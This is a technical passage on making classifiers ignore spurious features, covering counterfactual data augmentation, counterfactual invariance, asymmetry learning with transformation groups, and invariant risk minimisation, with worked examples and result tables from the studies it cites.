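The gains on photographs were smaller. Sauer and Geiger measured how much accuracy dropped when an object appeared on a random background instead of one typical of its class. Training with the recombined images reduced this drop from 7.3 to 3.3 points. Most of the reduction came from a 2.8-point fall in accuracy on typical backgrounds; accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, from 78.9% to 80.1%.

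### An annotator who assumes the likeliest case

Even if every edit is correct, the generated examples may leave out some counterfactual versions. Mouli and colleagues study this using an example with straightforward and sarcastic reviewers. An annotator must rewrite a review that has good content and a positive tone so that it has the opposite sentiment. The odds are nine to one that the reviewer is straightforward and liked the product, so the annotator assumes this and writes a negative version.

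If the writer was sarcastic, the correct alternative is a neutral review. The annotator never produces one, so training pushes Γ to treat positive and negative reviews alike but doesn't stop it from treating neutral ones differently.

Mouli and colleagues use the term *context-guessing machine* for anyone or anything that infers the most likely value of Z from the input and generates counterfactuals as if that guess were certain. They prove that a representation trained to be invariant to these counterfactuals is, in general, not counterfactual-invariant.

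The proof compares two sets of inputs. The first contains everything x could have become with Z set to z', and the second contains only what x could have become if the guess about Z is right. The second set is contained in the first, because assuming a value of Z can rule out some noise values that are consistent with x but can't add any that are inconsistent with it. So the guesser produces only genuine counterfactuals, but it may miss some.

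In the review example, the gap closes if the annotator also edits neutral reviews. In this model, only sarcastic writers who like the product write neutrally, so the annotator would guess correctly and write a positive version. That edit links neutral reviews to the rest. The gap remains if the training data contain no neutral reviews.

In Mouli and colleagues' numerical example, generated counterfactuals fail to teach the invariance even when the guesser edits every possible input. In the earlier model X = Z + 2U, the input 1 most likely comes from Z = −1 and U = 1. The guesser uses these values, so changing Z to 1 gives 3. In the same way, it links −1 to −3. It never links 1 to −1, because that would require using U = 0.

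A representation that records only the sign of X therefore passes every check based on the guessed counterfactuals. But when U = 0, which happens in 20% of cases, changing Z moves X between −1 and 1 and so changes the output. A test that used the same guesser would measure a flip rate of zero.

The remedy is to sample the context instead of always choosing the most likely one. For 1,000 positive reviews, developers could tell annotators that the writer liked the product in about 900 cases and disliked it in the other 100. Annotators would then have to imagine why someone who disliked a product wrote a cheerful review, and what that person would have written otherwise. A language model asked for a single rewrite may also assume the most likely writer, so it makes sense to ask it for versions by several kinds of writer.

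### Generators trained on confounded data

A generator has to learn what Z looks like from data, often the same data from which the classifier learned the spurious correlation. For example, if every zero in the training set is red, a standard generator can't produce a green one.

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) examine which kinds of augmentation remove confounding in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*. They measure confounding by the mutual information between the feature that determines the label, such as a digit's shape, and a spurious one, such as its colour. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two are independent. Generating images with the shape, the colour, or both set independently of everything else makes it zero.

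Altering the finished image doesn't have this effect. CutMix, a common augmentation method, pastes patches of one image into another, but the digit within each patch keeps its usual colours. Reddy and colleagues recommend changing only the shape, and the label to match, because this takes one intervention no matter how many spurious features there are.

The experiments tested several methods on digits and on photographs of faces. For the faces, the task was to recognise hair colour and the spurious variable was sex. The training data had strong spurious associations and the test data had none.

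| Training method | Coloured digits | Digits with coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70% | 50% | 42% | 91% |
| Repeating examples without the association | 75% | 57% | 45% | 93% |
| CutMix | 44% | 32% | 17% | 91% |
| Sauer and Geiger's network | 42% | 48% | 44% | 73% |
| New label feature, adversarial generator | 61% | 41% | 18% | 91% |
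| New label feature, variational autoencoder | 69% | 52% | 32% | 91% |
| New label feature, diffusion model | 80% | 74% | 63% | 95% |

The last three rows use the same intervention with different generators. The adversarial generator did worse than ordinary training on every dataset, while the diffusion model did best on all of them. The quality of the generator seems to matter more than which variable it changes.

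Sauer and Geiger's network did much worse on these digit datasets than in its original test. Part of the reason may be that it has no separate control for thickness, and in these datasets the digits 0 to 4 were also always thin and 5 to 9 always thick.

Reddy and colleagues trained the generators in the last three rows on the small part of the training data that lacks the spurious association. Like rebalancing, the method therefore needs examples of the rare combinations, and these generators could not be trained this way if the association were perfect.

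### Notes that another caregiver would have written

Feder and colleagues address a similar problem in clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a classifier can learn to predict a diagnosis from a caregiver's writing style. Writing style then stops being a reliable predictor at another hospital. The required counterfactual is the note a different caregiver would have written about the same patient.

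A model that learns a doctor's writing style from the notes alone can change the medical content along with the style. Suppose one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A model imitating this doctor may invent blood pressure readings for other patients.

To avoid this, Feder and colleagues use records of medications and laboratory results to find similar patients. They also use the fact that a hospital stay produces several notes. Suppose patients i and j are similar and had the same caregiver at first, but caregiver c wrote j's discharge summary. With each note represented as a vector, the estimated summary that c would have written for i is

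x_i(c) = earlier note of i + (summary of j − earlier note of j)

This assumes that the change of caregiver would have affected both patients' notes equally.

They trained classifiers to recognise medical conditions on notes from one hospital database and tested them on notes from elsewhere. Compared with ordinary training, the generated summaries raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. The summaries also did better than reweighting and an MMD penalty. Just asking a language model to write more examples helped slightly on the original data, but did worse than all of these methods on the new data.

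A second experiment tested the prediction of restaurant ratings from reviews, with mention of food as the spurious variable. A language model rewrote each review in the style of similar reviews that differed in whether they mentioned food. When the association between food mentions and ratings changed, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting, 75% with the rewritten reviews and 62% with unguided generation.

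Augmentation can beat reweighting because it doesn't rely on a few rare examples. Suppose Y and Z each have two equally common values and agree in 99% of cases. Reweighting gives each example where they disagree a weight of 50 and every other example a weight of about 0.5, so 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 400. If the counterfactuals are correct, augmentation weights all 10,000 examples equally.

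Training on generated counterfactuals can introduce an error that more data can't remove. Feder and colleagues prove a bound on a classifier's error that includes the average distance between the generated and true counterfactual distributions. Other parts of the bound shrink as the training set grows, but this one shrinks only if the generator improves. They suggest estimating the distance by comparing generated notes with real ones from similar patients. Like any comparison of distributions, this can't confirm that a generated note belongs to the right patient.

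### Generated answers for reward models

Developers may not know every spurious variable that a reward model has picked up, so Srivastava and colleagues generate training pairs without naming any of these variables. They ask a language model which qualities, such as factual accuracy, make an answer good, then have it rewrite answers to improve or worsen one quality. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

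This alone could teach a new shortcut, because a clearer answer may also be longer. So they also pair answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to score both answers equally. Neither answer addresses that question, so a model that still prefers the longer one is penalized. This is weaker than counterfactual invariance, though, because a model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off topic.

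On RewardBench, a 9-billion-parameter model that compares answers in pairs reached 81.2% accuracy with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM, an earlier augmentation method, and 87.8% with the new method. When a weaker language model wrote the training pairs, the new method's advantage over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge of what makes a good answer.

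reWordBench tests invariance more directly by making changes that should not affect the ranking of answers, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench with the new method and 21.5% lower with RRM, so most of the new method's improvement over RRM was in general accuracy.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried pairs that are closer to the definition of counterfactual invariance. They rewrote the worse answer so that its content matched the better one's while its style stayed the same, and trained the model to score the rewrite and the better answer equally. This variant did best on reWordBench of those they tried.

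### Measuring reliance with imperfect rewrites

Generated counterfactuals can also test an existing model, but a flawed rewrite can make an invariant model look biased. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so the reward model appeared to penalize initial vowels.

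The solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the initial vowel but not the spelling mistakes. It also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero as the number of added mistakes increased, while the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average effect under two assumptions:

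- The unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This fails if, for example, the language model adds more detail when it makes a review positive than when it makes one negative.
- The unintended changes add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the attribute under test.

For several leading reward models, this method gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

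The method estimates an average, however, so opposite effects on different answers can cancel out.

Ravuru and Srivastava check each edit before using it. After GPT-4o removes a suspect pattern from a text, a program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model judges whether the meaning is the same. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 still had the correct label.

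Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average. If 6% of edits really change the label, and the classifier correctly lowers the original label's probability by 50 points for each, those edits alone produce an average drop of 3 points. Effects close to the threshold are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

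They use the confirmed patterns to build balanced groups of real examples, then retrain the last layer of the classifier on those groups rather than on the edited texts. On a collection of online comments, this raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier result with groups labelled by hand (70.1%). Developers can thus use generated counterfactuals to find what to rebalance, even if the counterfactuals aren't good enough to train on.

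Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, apply generated counterfactuals to classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They generate 16 images for each patient, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages, and measure how much the predictions vary, how often the decision changes and the average loss.

To test these measures, they made classifiers increasingly biased in three ways, which gave nine steps from less to more bias. The ordinary loss on real images rose at an average of 6.3 of these steps. The average loss over the generated images rose at 8.7, so it was a better guide to which of two classifiers was more biased.

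The absolute flip rates are harder to interpret. On X-rays from a second database, the rate was 14.3% for the classifier with no added bias, 15.8% for the one with the strongest sex bias from its training data and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. The classifier with no added bias may still rely on age or sex, or the generator may have changed signs of disease when it changed age or sex. Regenerating each X-ray with the patient's actual age and sex would help separate these explanations, because any decisions that changed would be due to the generator alone.

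## What can be learned when the spurious variable never varies in training?

If every photograph in a training set is upright, neither penalties nor rebalanced data can teach a classifier to ignore rotation, because both need examples with different values of the spurious variable. Developers could add rotated copies, but they would first have to decide that rotation is irrelevant. That assumption is safe for photographs of dogs but not for handwritten 6s and 9s.

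Mouli and Ribeiro's 2021 method uses the training labels to make this decision. It starts by assuming invariance to every transformation on a list, which might include rotations, mirror flips and colour changes. It drops an assumption only if keeping it would noticeably reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

The idea comes from research on how children learn. When young children learn that responding to cue D with action F earns a treat, they assume that responding to F with D will also earn one, without having seen it happen. Monkeys and baboons do not make this assumption. In the talk *Asymmetry Learning and OOD Robustness*, Ribeiro says that a defining feature of human intelligence is that we assume symmetries until the data show that a task needs an asymmetry.

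### Groups of transformations

A *transformation group* is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, a way to undo each member, and the result of carrying out any two members in a row. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but rotations by 0 and 90 degrees alone do not, because two 90-degree rotations make a 180-degree rotation, which isn't in the set. Blurring a picture can't belong to any group, because nothing undoes it.

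The 2021 method also requires each group to be finite and its transformations to be linear, so that a matrix can apply each one to the list of pixel values. Rotations by quarter-turns qualify because they only rearrange pixels. So do the six ways of reordering an image's red, green and blue channels, and all the ways of reordering a sequence. Groups can also be combined, so the four rotations and a vertical flip, for example, generate a group of eight transformations.

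### Why the order of transformations matters

The earlier example with swapped letters showed that a representation can ignore a transformation of the observed input without being counterfactual-invariant. Theorem 1 of Mouli and Ribeiro states that counterfactual invariance implies this ordinary kind of invariance, but not the reverse. The implication holds because applying one more irrelevant transformation to the finished input gives an input that could have arisen anyway. Their counterexample to the reverse is a picture of a thin rod.

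The label is whether the rod is upright or flat, so quarter-turns are relevant and sideways shifts are not. The hidden standard form is an upright rod in the centre of the picture. Let Γ be the sum of the pixel values in the middle row. A sideways shift only moves pixels along their rows, with those that leave at one edge reappearing at the other, so it doesn't change Γ. In training, where nothing is shifted, Γ also separates the labels perfectly, because the middle row crosses an upright rod at one point but contains the whole of a flat one.

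If the upright rod is shifted five pixels sideways before it is turned, it ends up flat but five rows away from the middle, so Γ falls to zero. The representation has changed even though only the irrelevant shift is different. In a similar test on larger images, the task was to predict how far the image had been turned. A network built to ignore sideways shifts scored 100% in training but 75% on images shifted before the turn.

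By Theorem 2, the two kinds of invariance coincide when the irrelevant transformations form a *normal subgroup* of the group generated by all the transformations, relevant and irrelevant. This means that for every irrelevant T and every S in the larger group, S T S⁻¹ (undo S, apply T, redo S) is also irrelevant. The rod example does not meet this condition, because turning the rod back, shifting it sideways and turning it again amounts to a vertical shift, which is not one of the irrelevant transformations.

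Whether the condition holds depends on which group is irrelevant. It holds if rotations are irrelevant and vertical flips are relevant, because flipping a picture vertically, turning it clockwise and flipping it back is the same as turning it anticlockwise, which is still a rotation. It fails if the roles are swapped, because turning a picture by 90 degrees, flipping it vertically and turning it back produces a horizontal flip, not a vertical one.

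The proof is short. If the condition holds, S T = T' S for some irrelevant T', so an irrelevant transformation that came early can move to the end, where Γ ignores it:

Γ(S T x) = Γ(T' S x) = Γ(S x)

The rest of the method assumes that this condition holds, so it only has to look for ordinary invariances.

### Finding weights that ignore a transformation

A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds them up and adds a constant. To find out which weights make this sum ignore a group G, Mouli and Ribeiro average all the transformations in the group. The result is known as the *Reynolds operator*:

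T̄ = (1/|G|) Σ T, summed over all T in G

where |G| is the number of transformations. Applying some member of the group before T̄ makes no difference, because combining every member with that one merely reorders the list. A neuron is therefore invariant to the group exactly when multiplying its weights by T̄ leaves them unchanged.

The smallest example has two inputs and a group of two transformations, doing nothing and swapping the inputs. Their matrices are

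| Do nothing | Swap | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 0 1 | ½ ½ |
| 0 1 | 1 0 | ½ ½ |

A neuron with weights (1, 1) computes x₁ + x₂, which stays the same when the inputs are swapped, and multiplying its weights by the average leaves them unchanged. A neuron with weights (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂, which changes sign after a swap, and multiplying its weights by the average gives (0, 0).

Any pair of weights is a mixture of these two directions,

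w = a(1, 1) + c(1, −1)

so the method can train a and c in place of the weights without losing any flexibility. Suppose that the second input is always 0 in training and that the label equals the first. Any weights with a + c = 1 fit perfectly. If a and c are both ½, the weights are (1, 0), and the prediction for the new input (0, 4) is 0. If a = 1 and c = 0, the weights are (1, 1), and the prediction is 4. The training data can't decide between them, but a penalty on using c favours the invariant solution. If the training data had included the input (0, 4) with the label 0, only the weights (1, 0) would have fitted, and the method would have had to use c and give up the invariance.

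### From one group to several

When the list contains several groups, some weight directions are invariant to all of them, some to only a few and some to none. Mouli and Ribeiro consider quarter-turns and reorderings of the colour channels, applied to a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three channels and so has 27 weights.

A quarter-turn moves corners to corners and edges to edges. A rotation-invariant filter therefore has three free weights per channel (corners, edges and centre), which makes nine in all. A filter that ignores the order of the channels must use the same nine weights in each of them. A filter that does both has only three free weights. The 27 dimensions therefore divide as follows:

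| Invariant to | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Rotation and channel order | 3 |
| Rotation only | 6 |
| Channel order only | 6 |
| Neither | 12 |

Theorem 3 shows how to make this division for any list of groups. The algorithm starts with the directions invariant to every group, then moves on to those invariant to fewer and fewer groups, each time removing any overlap with the directions it already has. Without removing the overlap, the directions for "rotation only" would include the three that are also invariant to channel order.

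The penalty depends on the least invariant kind of direction that the network uses. It equals the number of kinds that are more invariant than this one, whether or not the network uses them, plus the number of kinds in use at that lowest level of invariance. A filter that uses only the first row of the table has a penalty of 1. Using one of the two middle rows as well raises it to 2, using both raises it to 3, and using the last row raises it to 4. Because a count doesn't change smoothly, training uses a smooth approximation.

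As in the other methods, training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the penalty. Mouli and Ribeiro choose the largest λ that keeps accuracy on held-out training data within 5% of the best.

The number of combinations of groups grows very quickly. A sequence of ten numbers has 45 swaps of two positions, and therefore about 35 trillion sets of swaps. The algorithm usually doesn't have to check most of them, because it stops as soon as it has found as many directions as there are weights, and in the experiments this took less than a minute. But because it stops early, the penalty can be the same for weights with different invariances. For sequences of five numbers, Mouli and Ribeiro give two sets of weights that use the same directions and so have the same penalty, although only one of them gives the same output when the second and fourth numbers are swapped.

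### Digits

The image experiments used handwritten digits, each with a hidden standard form that was red and upright. The digits could be rotated by quarter-turns, flipped vertically or recoloured. In each task, some of these transformations were irrelevant and never occurred in training. The others varied in training, and the network had to predict them along with the digit. For example, when rotations and flips were irrelevant, the training digits were upright and came in several colours, and the network had to predict the digit and its colour. The test digits were also rotated and flipped.

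Mouli and Ribeiro compared their method with a standard image network and with one built to be invariant to all three groups. They used one dataset with all the digits and another with only 3s and 4s. None of the listed rotations or flips turns a 3 into a 4 or a 4 into a 3. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Irrelevant in the task | 3s and 4s: standard | 3s and 4s: forced invariance | 3s and 4s: new method | All digits: standard | All digits: forced invariance | All digits: new method |
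|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 | 16 | 94 | 89 | 16 | 91 |
| Colour | 15 | 50 | 94 | 5 | 48 | 89 |
| Rotation and flips | 55 | 32 | 96 | 26 | 44 | 63 |
| All three | 50 | 97 | 95 | 11 | 68 | 65 |

The standard network did well only when the test images had no new kind of variation. In the last row, where the task was to predict only the digit, it did no better than chance with two digits and barely better than chance with ten. The network with forced invariance did well on 3s and 4s when all three groups were irrelevant, but it couldn't predict colour or rotation when it was unable to detect them. The new method was the only one that did well on all four tasks with 3s and 4s.

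The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. When colour was irrelevant, the same network trained on 3s and 4s without the penalty (λ = 0) had a test accuracy of 15.7%. Setting λ to 0.1 raised this to 96.3%, while accuracy on held-out training data fell by less than one percentage point.

The full set of digits was harder. When all three groups were irrelevant, the new method's accuracy was 97.8% on digits like those in training but 65% on the transformed ones. An exactly invariant network would be equally accurate on both. This one was far from invariant, since transforming the digits must have changed its output for at least about a third of them.

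This failure follows from the method's rule for choosing λ, which allows a loss in accuracy of only 5%. The training labels are incompatible with rotation invariance because they distinguish 6s from 9s. An invariant network would have to guess between the two, which make up about a fifth of the digits, so its accuracy would fall by about 10 points. Forcing the invariance didn't solve the problem either, as the 68% in the table shows.

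### Sequences

In the sequence experiments, each input was ten whole numbers from 1 to 99, and the label was calculated from them. For the first three calculations in the table, the training sequences were sorted, and at test Mouli and Ribeiro reordered the numbers in ways that did not affect the label. For the last calculation, any reordering could change the label, so the training data included all orders.

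| Label | Reorderings that don't matter | Transformer | Best forced-invariant network | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ten numbers | All | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of all but the first | Any that keep the first in place | 12% | 11% | 42% |
| Sum of even positions minus sum of odd positions | Any within the even or the odd positions | 1% | 1% | 72% |
| How many numbers come before the first one below 20 | None | 100% | 23% | 96% |

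The new method again adapted to each task, but its results on the second and third calculations varied widely between runs, with margins of error of 19 and 27 points. It isn't clear that the penalty helped on the second calculation. The same network without a penalty averaged 80%, although its runs varied too much for that average to be reliable. The rule gave λ = 10 because accuracy on held-out sequences was close to 100% with or without the penalty. Those sequences were also sorted, so accuracy on them didn't show how the network would handle unsorted ones.

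This is a general weakness of choosing λ without any test-like data. It did little harm on the 3s and 4s, where strong penalties worked well on every task, but a developer with a single training set can't tell in advance whether strong penalties will work well on their problem.

### From groups to equivalence relations

Many changes that don't affect the label are not linear transformations of the input. *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-invariant Classification in OOD Tasks* therefore replaces the list of groups with a list of *equivalence relations*. An equivalence relation sorts the inputs into classes whose members count as alike in some respect. A symmetry transformation replaces an input with another member of its class. A group of rotations defines such classes by putting two pictures in the same class if one is a rotated copy of the other, but developers can also define classes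 directly.

We can illustrate this with a ball on a frictionless track. Each input gives the ball's height h in metres and its speed v in metres per second, and the label is whether it has enough energy to get over a 4-metre hill. All the training examples show balls at the moment of release, when v = 0. Two rules then fit the data perfectly:

h > 4

h + v²/20 > 4

The second rule adds the height that the ball could gain from its speed, taking gravity as 10 m/s². A ball at the bottom of the track moving at 10 m/s has h = 0 and v²/20 = 5, so it will get over the hill, which only the second rule predicts.

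Suppose the list contains two equivalence relations, "same energy" and "same speed". All the training balls have the same speed, but their labels differ, so the classifier must break the "same speed" symmetry. No two training balls have the same energy and different labels, so it can keep the "same energy" symmetry. Keeping it makes the output depend only on h + v²/20, which leads to the second rule. The 2021 method couldn't have found this symmetry, because trading height for speed is not a linear transformation of h and v.

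Asymmetry learning treats this reasoning as a search over causal models. Each model specifies which kinds of symmetry transformation affect the label, and the goal is to find the simplest model that explains the label changes in the training data. For the ball, a model in which neither kind affects the label contradicts the data, and a model in which both do is more complicated than necessary.

Mouli and Ribeiro show that, under certain *identifiability* conditions, the classifier this search finds is equally accurate on the training and test distributions. A causal model is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would single it out. The model in the ball example would not be identifiable if heavier balls always started higher up and the list also included a relation that allowed the mass to change. The labels would then depend on height in one model and on mass in another, and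 both models would be equally simple. The paper demonstrates asymmetry learning on two physics tasks, where it produced counterfactually invariant representations.

The same group later applied the preference for simple causal models to forecasting. *MetaPhysiCa* (2023) uses examples that may come from several unlabelled environments to learn equations for how quickly a physical system's state changes. It compares the predicted rates of change with rates estimated from the data, and a penalty on the size of the causal structure drives most of the structure's possible terms to zero.

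A preference for simple equations helps only if the correct equation is simpler than the alternatives. The acceleration of a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle. For swings of up to 10 degrees, the sine differs from the angle (in radians) by at most about 0.5%, so an equation that uses the angle fits almost as well and has just as many terms. But at 90 degrees, the angle is 57% larger than its sine. If all the training swings are small, measurement errors could easily hide the tiny difference between the two equations.

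### When the list or the assumption is wrong

These methods can only find symmetries that developers put on the list. If the only rotations on the list are quarter-turns, a model that is invariant to them may still change its output when a user uploads the same photograph tilted by 30 degrees. Developers might make the list very long and use the labels to rule out symmetries that don't belong.

But the labels can rule out a symmetry only if the training data contain evidence against it. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to recognise normal chest X-rays and includes mirror flips among the candidate symmetries. In nearly everyone, the heart points to the left, but in people with a condition called dextrocardia it points to the right. If, by chance, the training data include no such patient, nothing in them contradicts invariance to mirror flips, and the classifier will call a mirrored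 chest normal even though the heart's direction matters. An ordinary network might make the same mistake, but this method pushes the network towards it.

Training data can also contain evidence against an invariance that is too rare to change the result of the test. Suppose 6% of the images in a set of road signs are arrows, half pointing left and half right, and mirror flips don't affect any other label. A flip-invariant classifier can't tell left arrows from right ones, so it gets half of them wrong, which lowers its overall accuracy by only 3 points. This loss would be small enough to pass the 5% rule. Developers should therefore check accuracy for each label before accepting an invariance.

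*Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of symmetry. A *marginal* symmetry means that transformed inputs are as common as the originals, which is false of a collection of upright photographs. A *conditional* symmetry of the kind needed here means that transforming an input does not change the distribution of its label. The paper develops statistical tests for conditional symmetry, but like the independence tests discussed earlier, they need examples of the missing values.

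A small set of flipped and relabeled images can therefore be more informative than a much larger set of upright ones. Suppose that flipping an image would change the correct label in 10% of cases. If developers flip 50 randomly chosen images and experts relabel them, the probability of finding no changed label is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A sample of this size would still miss rare exceptions such as dextrocardia, so developers also need to ask experts which exceptions exist.

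## How does this differ from invariance across environments and from fairness criteria?

Developers often don't know which variable is spurious, so they can't record it or list the transformations that might change it. They may instead have data from several environments, such as hospitals or websites. *Domain-invariant* methods learn a representation that is statistically similar in every environment, on the assumption that misleading associations differ between environments and reliable ones don't.

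Counterfactual invariance compares versions of a single case, so it makes sense even if all the data come from one website. The independence penalties need only one dataset, as long as it records Z. Domain-invariant methods compare whole environments, so they need data from at least two, but they don't need a record of Z.

### What should stay the same?

Write E for the environment label. Three common requirements are:

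- *Marginal distribution matching* requires Γ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment, or Γ(X) ⊥ E.
- *Conditional distribution matching* requires this only among cases with the same label, or Γ(X) ⊥ E | Y.
- *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires a single classifier w on top of Γ to have the lowest possible risk in every environment at once.

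In symbols, IRM requires that for every environment e

w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v ∘ Γ)

where R_e is the risk in environment e and v ranges over all classifiers that take Γ(X) as input. This is hard to enforce directly. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which fixes a simple classifier and penalises the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to it. A gradient of zero means that no small change to the classifier would help in that environment.

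The synthetic data of Jiang and Veitch, described earlier, show how the requirements differ. The spurious feature indicates the correct label in 95% of cases in one training environment and 70% in the other, and the two labels are equally common. Suppose Γ contains only the spurious feature. Under cross-entropy loss, the best classifier using Γ assigns the indicated label a probability of 95% in the first environment and 70% in the second, so Γ fails IRM's requirement. It also fails conditional matching, because when the label is 1, the feature indicates 1 in 95% of cases in the first environment and 70% in the second.

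Marginal matching allows the spurious feature, because the feature indicates each label half the time in both environments. If the environments are equal in size, the spurious feature predicts the label correctly in 82.5% of training cases and the core feature does so in 75%, so a learner limited to one feature under marginal matching would use the spurious one.

### An environment is not a spurious variable

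Veitch and colleagues warn against reading the two matching conditions as the independence signatures with E in place of Z, although they look alike. In their example, Z is the score a reviewer gives and E is the website that carries the review. Every score occurs on every website. A helpfulness classifier should perhaps ignore the score, but nobody would expect the quality of a review to be counterfactually invariant to the website. If a site limits reviews to 50 words, the same customer would have written a less informative review there, and a good classifier's output should reflect that.

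The formulas can match because of how the environments differ. Suppose the data are anti-causal and the environment E affects only the confounder U. Then every open path from E to the invariant part of the input passes through Y, so the two are independent given Y. Veitch and colleagues call the resemblance to the signature for Z essentially a coincidence.

Sometimes the source is the variable a model should ignore, as in Tan and colleagues' study of clinical notes. But that is a judgement about the task, and a column of hospital names in the data isn't enough to justify it.

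### Which method fits which causal structure?

Wang and Veitch ask when a domain-invariant method pushes a model towards counterfactual invariance. They assume that Z and U are unobserved, that U is a common cause of Z and the label, and that only the distribution of U changes between environments. They prove that every such set of environments belongs to one of three families. Two are familiar: anti-causal data and *confounded outcome* data, which is causal-direction data where U affects the label separately from the invariant part of the input. In the third, *confounded descendant*, the invariant part consists of the label's direct causes, while the rest of the input can include the label's effects. An example is predicting a disease from records that contain both risk factors and symptoms.

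| Causal structure | Condition that follows from counterfactual invariance | Is IRM suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Γ(X) ⊥ E given Y | Only after reweighting the labels |
| Confounded outcome | Γ(X) ⊥ E | Not in general |
| Confounded descendant | Y ⊥ E given Γ(X) | Yes |

Suppose a disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers everywhere, but half of the patients smoke at one hospital and a fifth at another. A representation that records only smoking satisfies the condition in the last row, because smokers and non-smokers each have the same risk at both hospitals. It fails marginal matching because the share of smokers differs, and it fails conditional matching because smokers make up 80% of the sick patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second. Either kind of matching would remove smoking from the representation, even though smoking causes the disease.

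The condition in the last row also requires the representation to keep all the information about the label that the invariant part contains. A constant representation is counterfactually invariant but fails the condition in this example, because 12.5% of patients have the disease at the first hospital and 8% at the second.

For anti-causal data, IRM usually has no solution if label frequencies differ between environments, because the best classifier depends on those frequencies. Wang and Veitch fix this by giving each example the weight P₀(Y)/P_e(Y), where P₀ is a reference distribution that all environments share. Researchers who use IRM often balance the labels this way without reporting it. Wang and Veitch point out that this step changes which causal structure the method assumes, and that even the toy example in the original IRM paper depends on it.

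Like the signatures for Z, the conditions in the table don't guarantee counterfactual invariance, and choosing the wrong one can increase reliance on the spurious factors. This may help explain why, according to Wang and Veitch, no domain-invariant method consistently beats ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are anti-causal, so the table implies that conditional matching should outperform marginal matching, and one comparison found that it consistently did.

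*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tries to avoid the choice by learning the causal structure and the representation together. It measures how far a representation is from satisfying each of three such independence conditions, then selects a structure by combining these measurements with the worst risk across environments. The selection must include risk because a constant representation satisfies both matching conditions perfectly under any structure.

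### Learning the unstable part as well

Jiang and Veitch designed their method, ACTIR, for anti-causal data in which nobody has recorded Z. It learns two functions: g, which should depend only on the invariant part of the input, and h, which should depend only on the part that Z affects. The predictor for environment e combines them as

f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e h(X)

where the outputs are scores that a final step turns into probabilities. Only the matrix M_e may differ between environments, so a feature whose relation to the label is unstable belongs in h.

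The second ingredient is an independence that doesn't mention Z. If g and h depend on the right parts, then g(X) ⊥ h(X) | Y. This assumes that the invariant part doesn't affect the rest of the input, as when one can change the object in a photograph without changing the background. Conditional independence is hard to measure, so they enforce the weaker condition

E[g(X) · (h(X) − E[h(X) | Y])] = 0

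Training then optimizes g for accuracy when used alone and f_e for accuracy in its own environment. Penalties push M_e towards its best value and push g and h towards satisfying the condition above.

In Jiang and Veitch's coloured-digit test, the digits 0 to 4 have label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 have label 1. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses shape alone can reach 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 95% of cases in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% at test. In the other test, Camelyon17, the task is to predict whether a tissue image contains a tumour. They trained on images from three hospitals, chose the settings on a fourth and tested on a fifth.

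| Method | Digits | Digits, after tuning on 10 test examples | Tumours at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28% | 27% | 71% |
| IRM | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| MAML (trains a model to adapt quickly) | 22% | 75% | 70% |
| ACTIR | 70% | 85% | 78% |

The digit results probably overstate what a developer could achieve, because Jiang and Veitch chose the settings on an environment very close to the test environment, one in which colour matched the label only 20% of the time. The hospital result doesn't have this problem, and its six-point improvement over IRM is encouraging, although each method's standard error is around two points.

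### When the environments are too similar

Domain-invariant methods can only remove associations that change between the training environments. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary the right factors. If every hospital in the training set scans its sickest patients with the same type of portable scanner, the marks it leaves on the images will predict illness equally well at all of them. A developer who has recorded the scanner type as Z could still penalise reliance on it.

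Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make this precise for linear models with normally distributed data. In one version of their model, the spurious features in environment e are

X_sp = μ_e Y + noise

so μ_e measures how strongly they depend on the label. If μ_e is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. If it varies, the required sample size is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how different the environments are. Halving the differences quadruples the data needed, so a few very different hospitals can be worth more than many similar ones.

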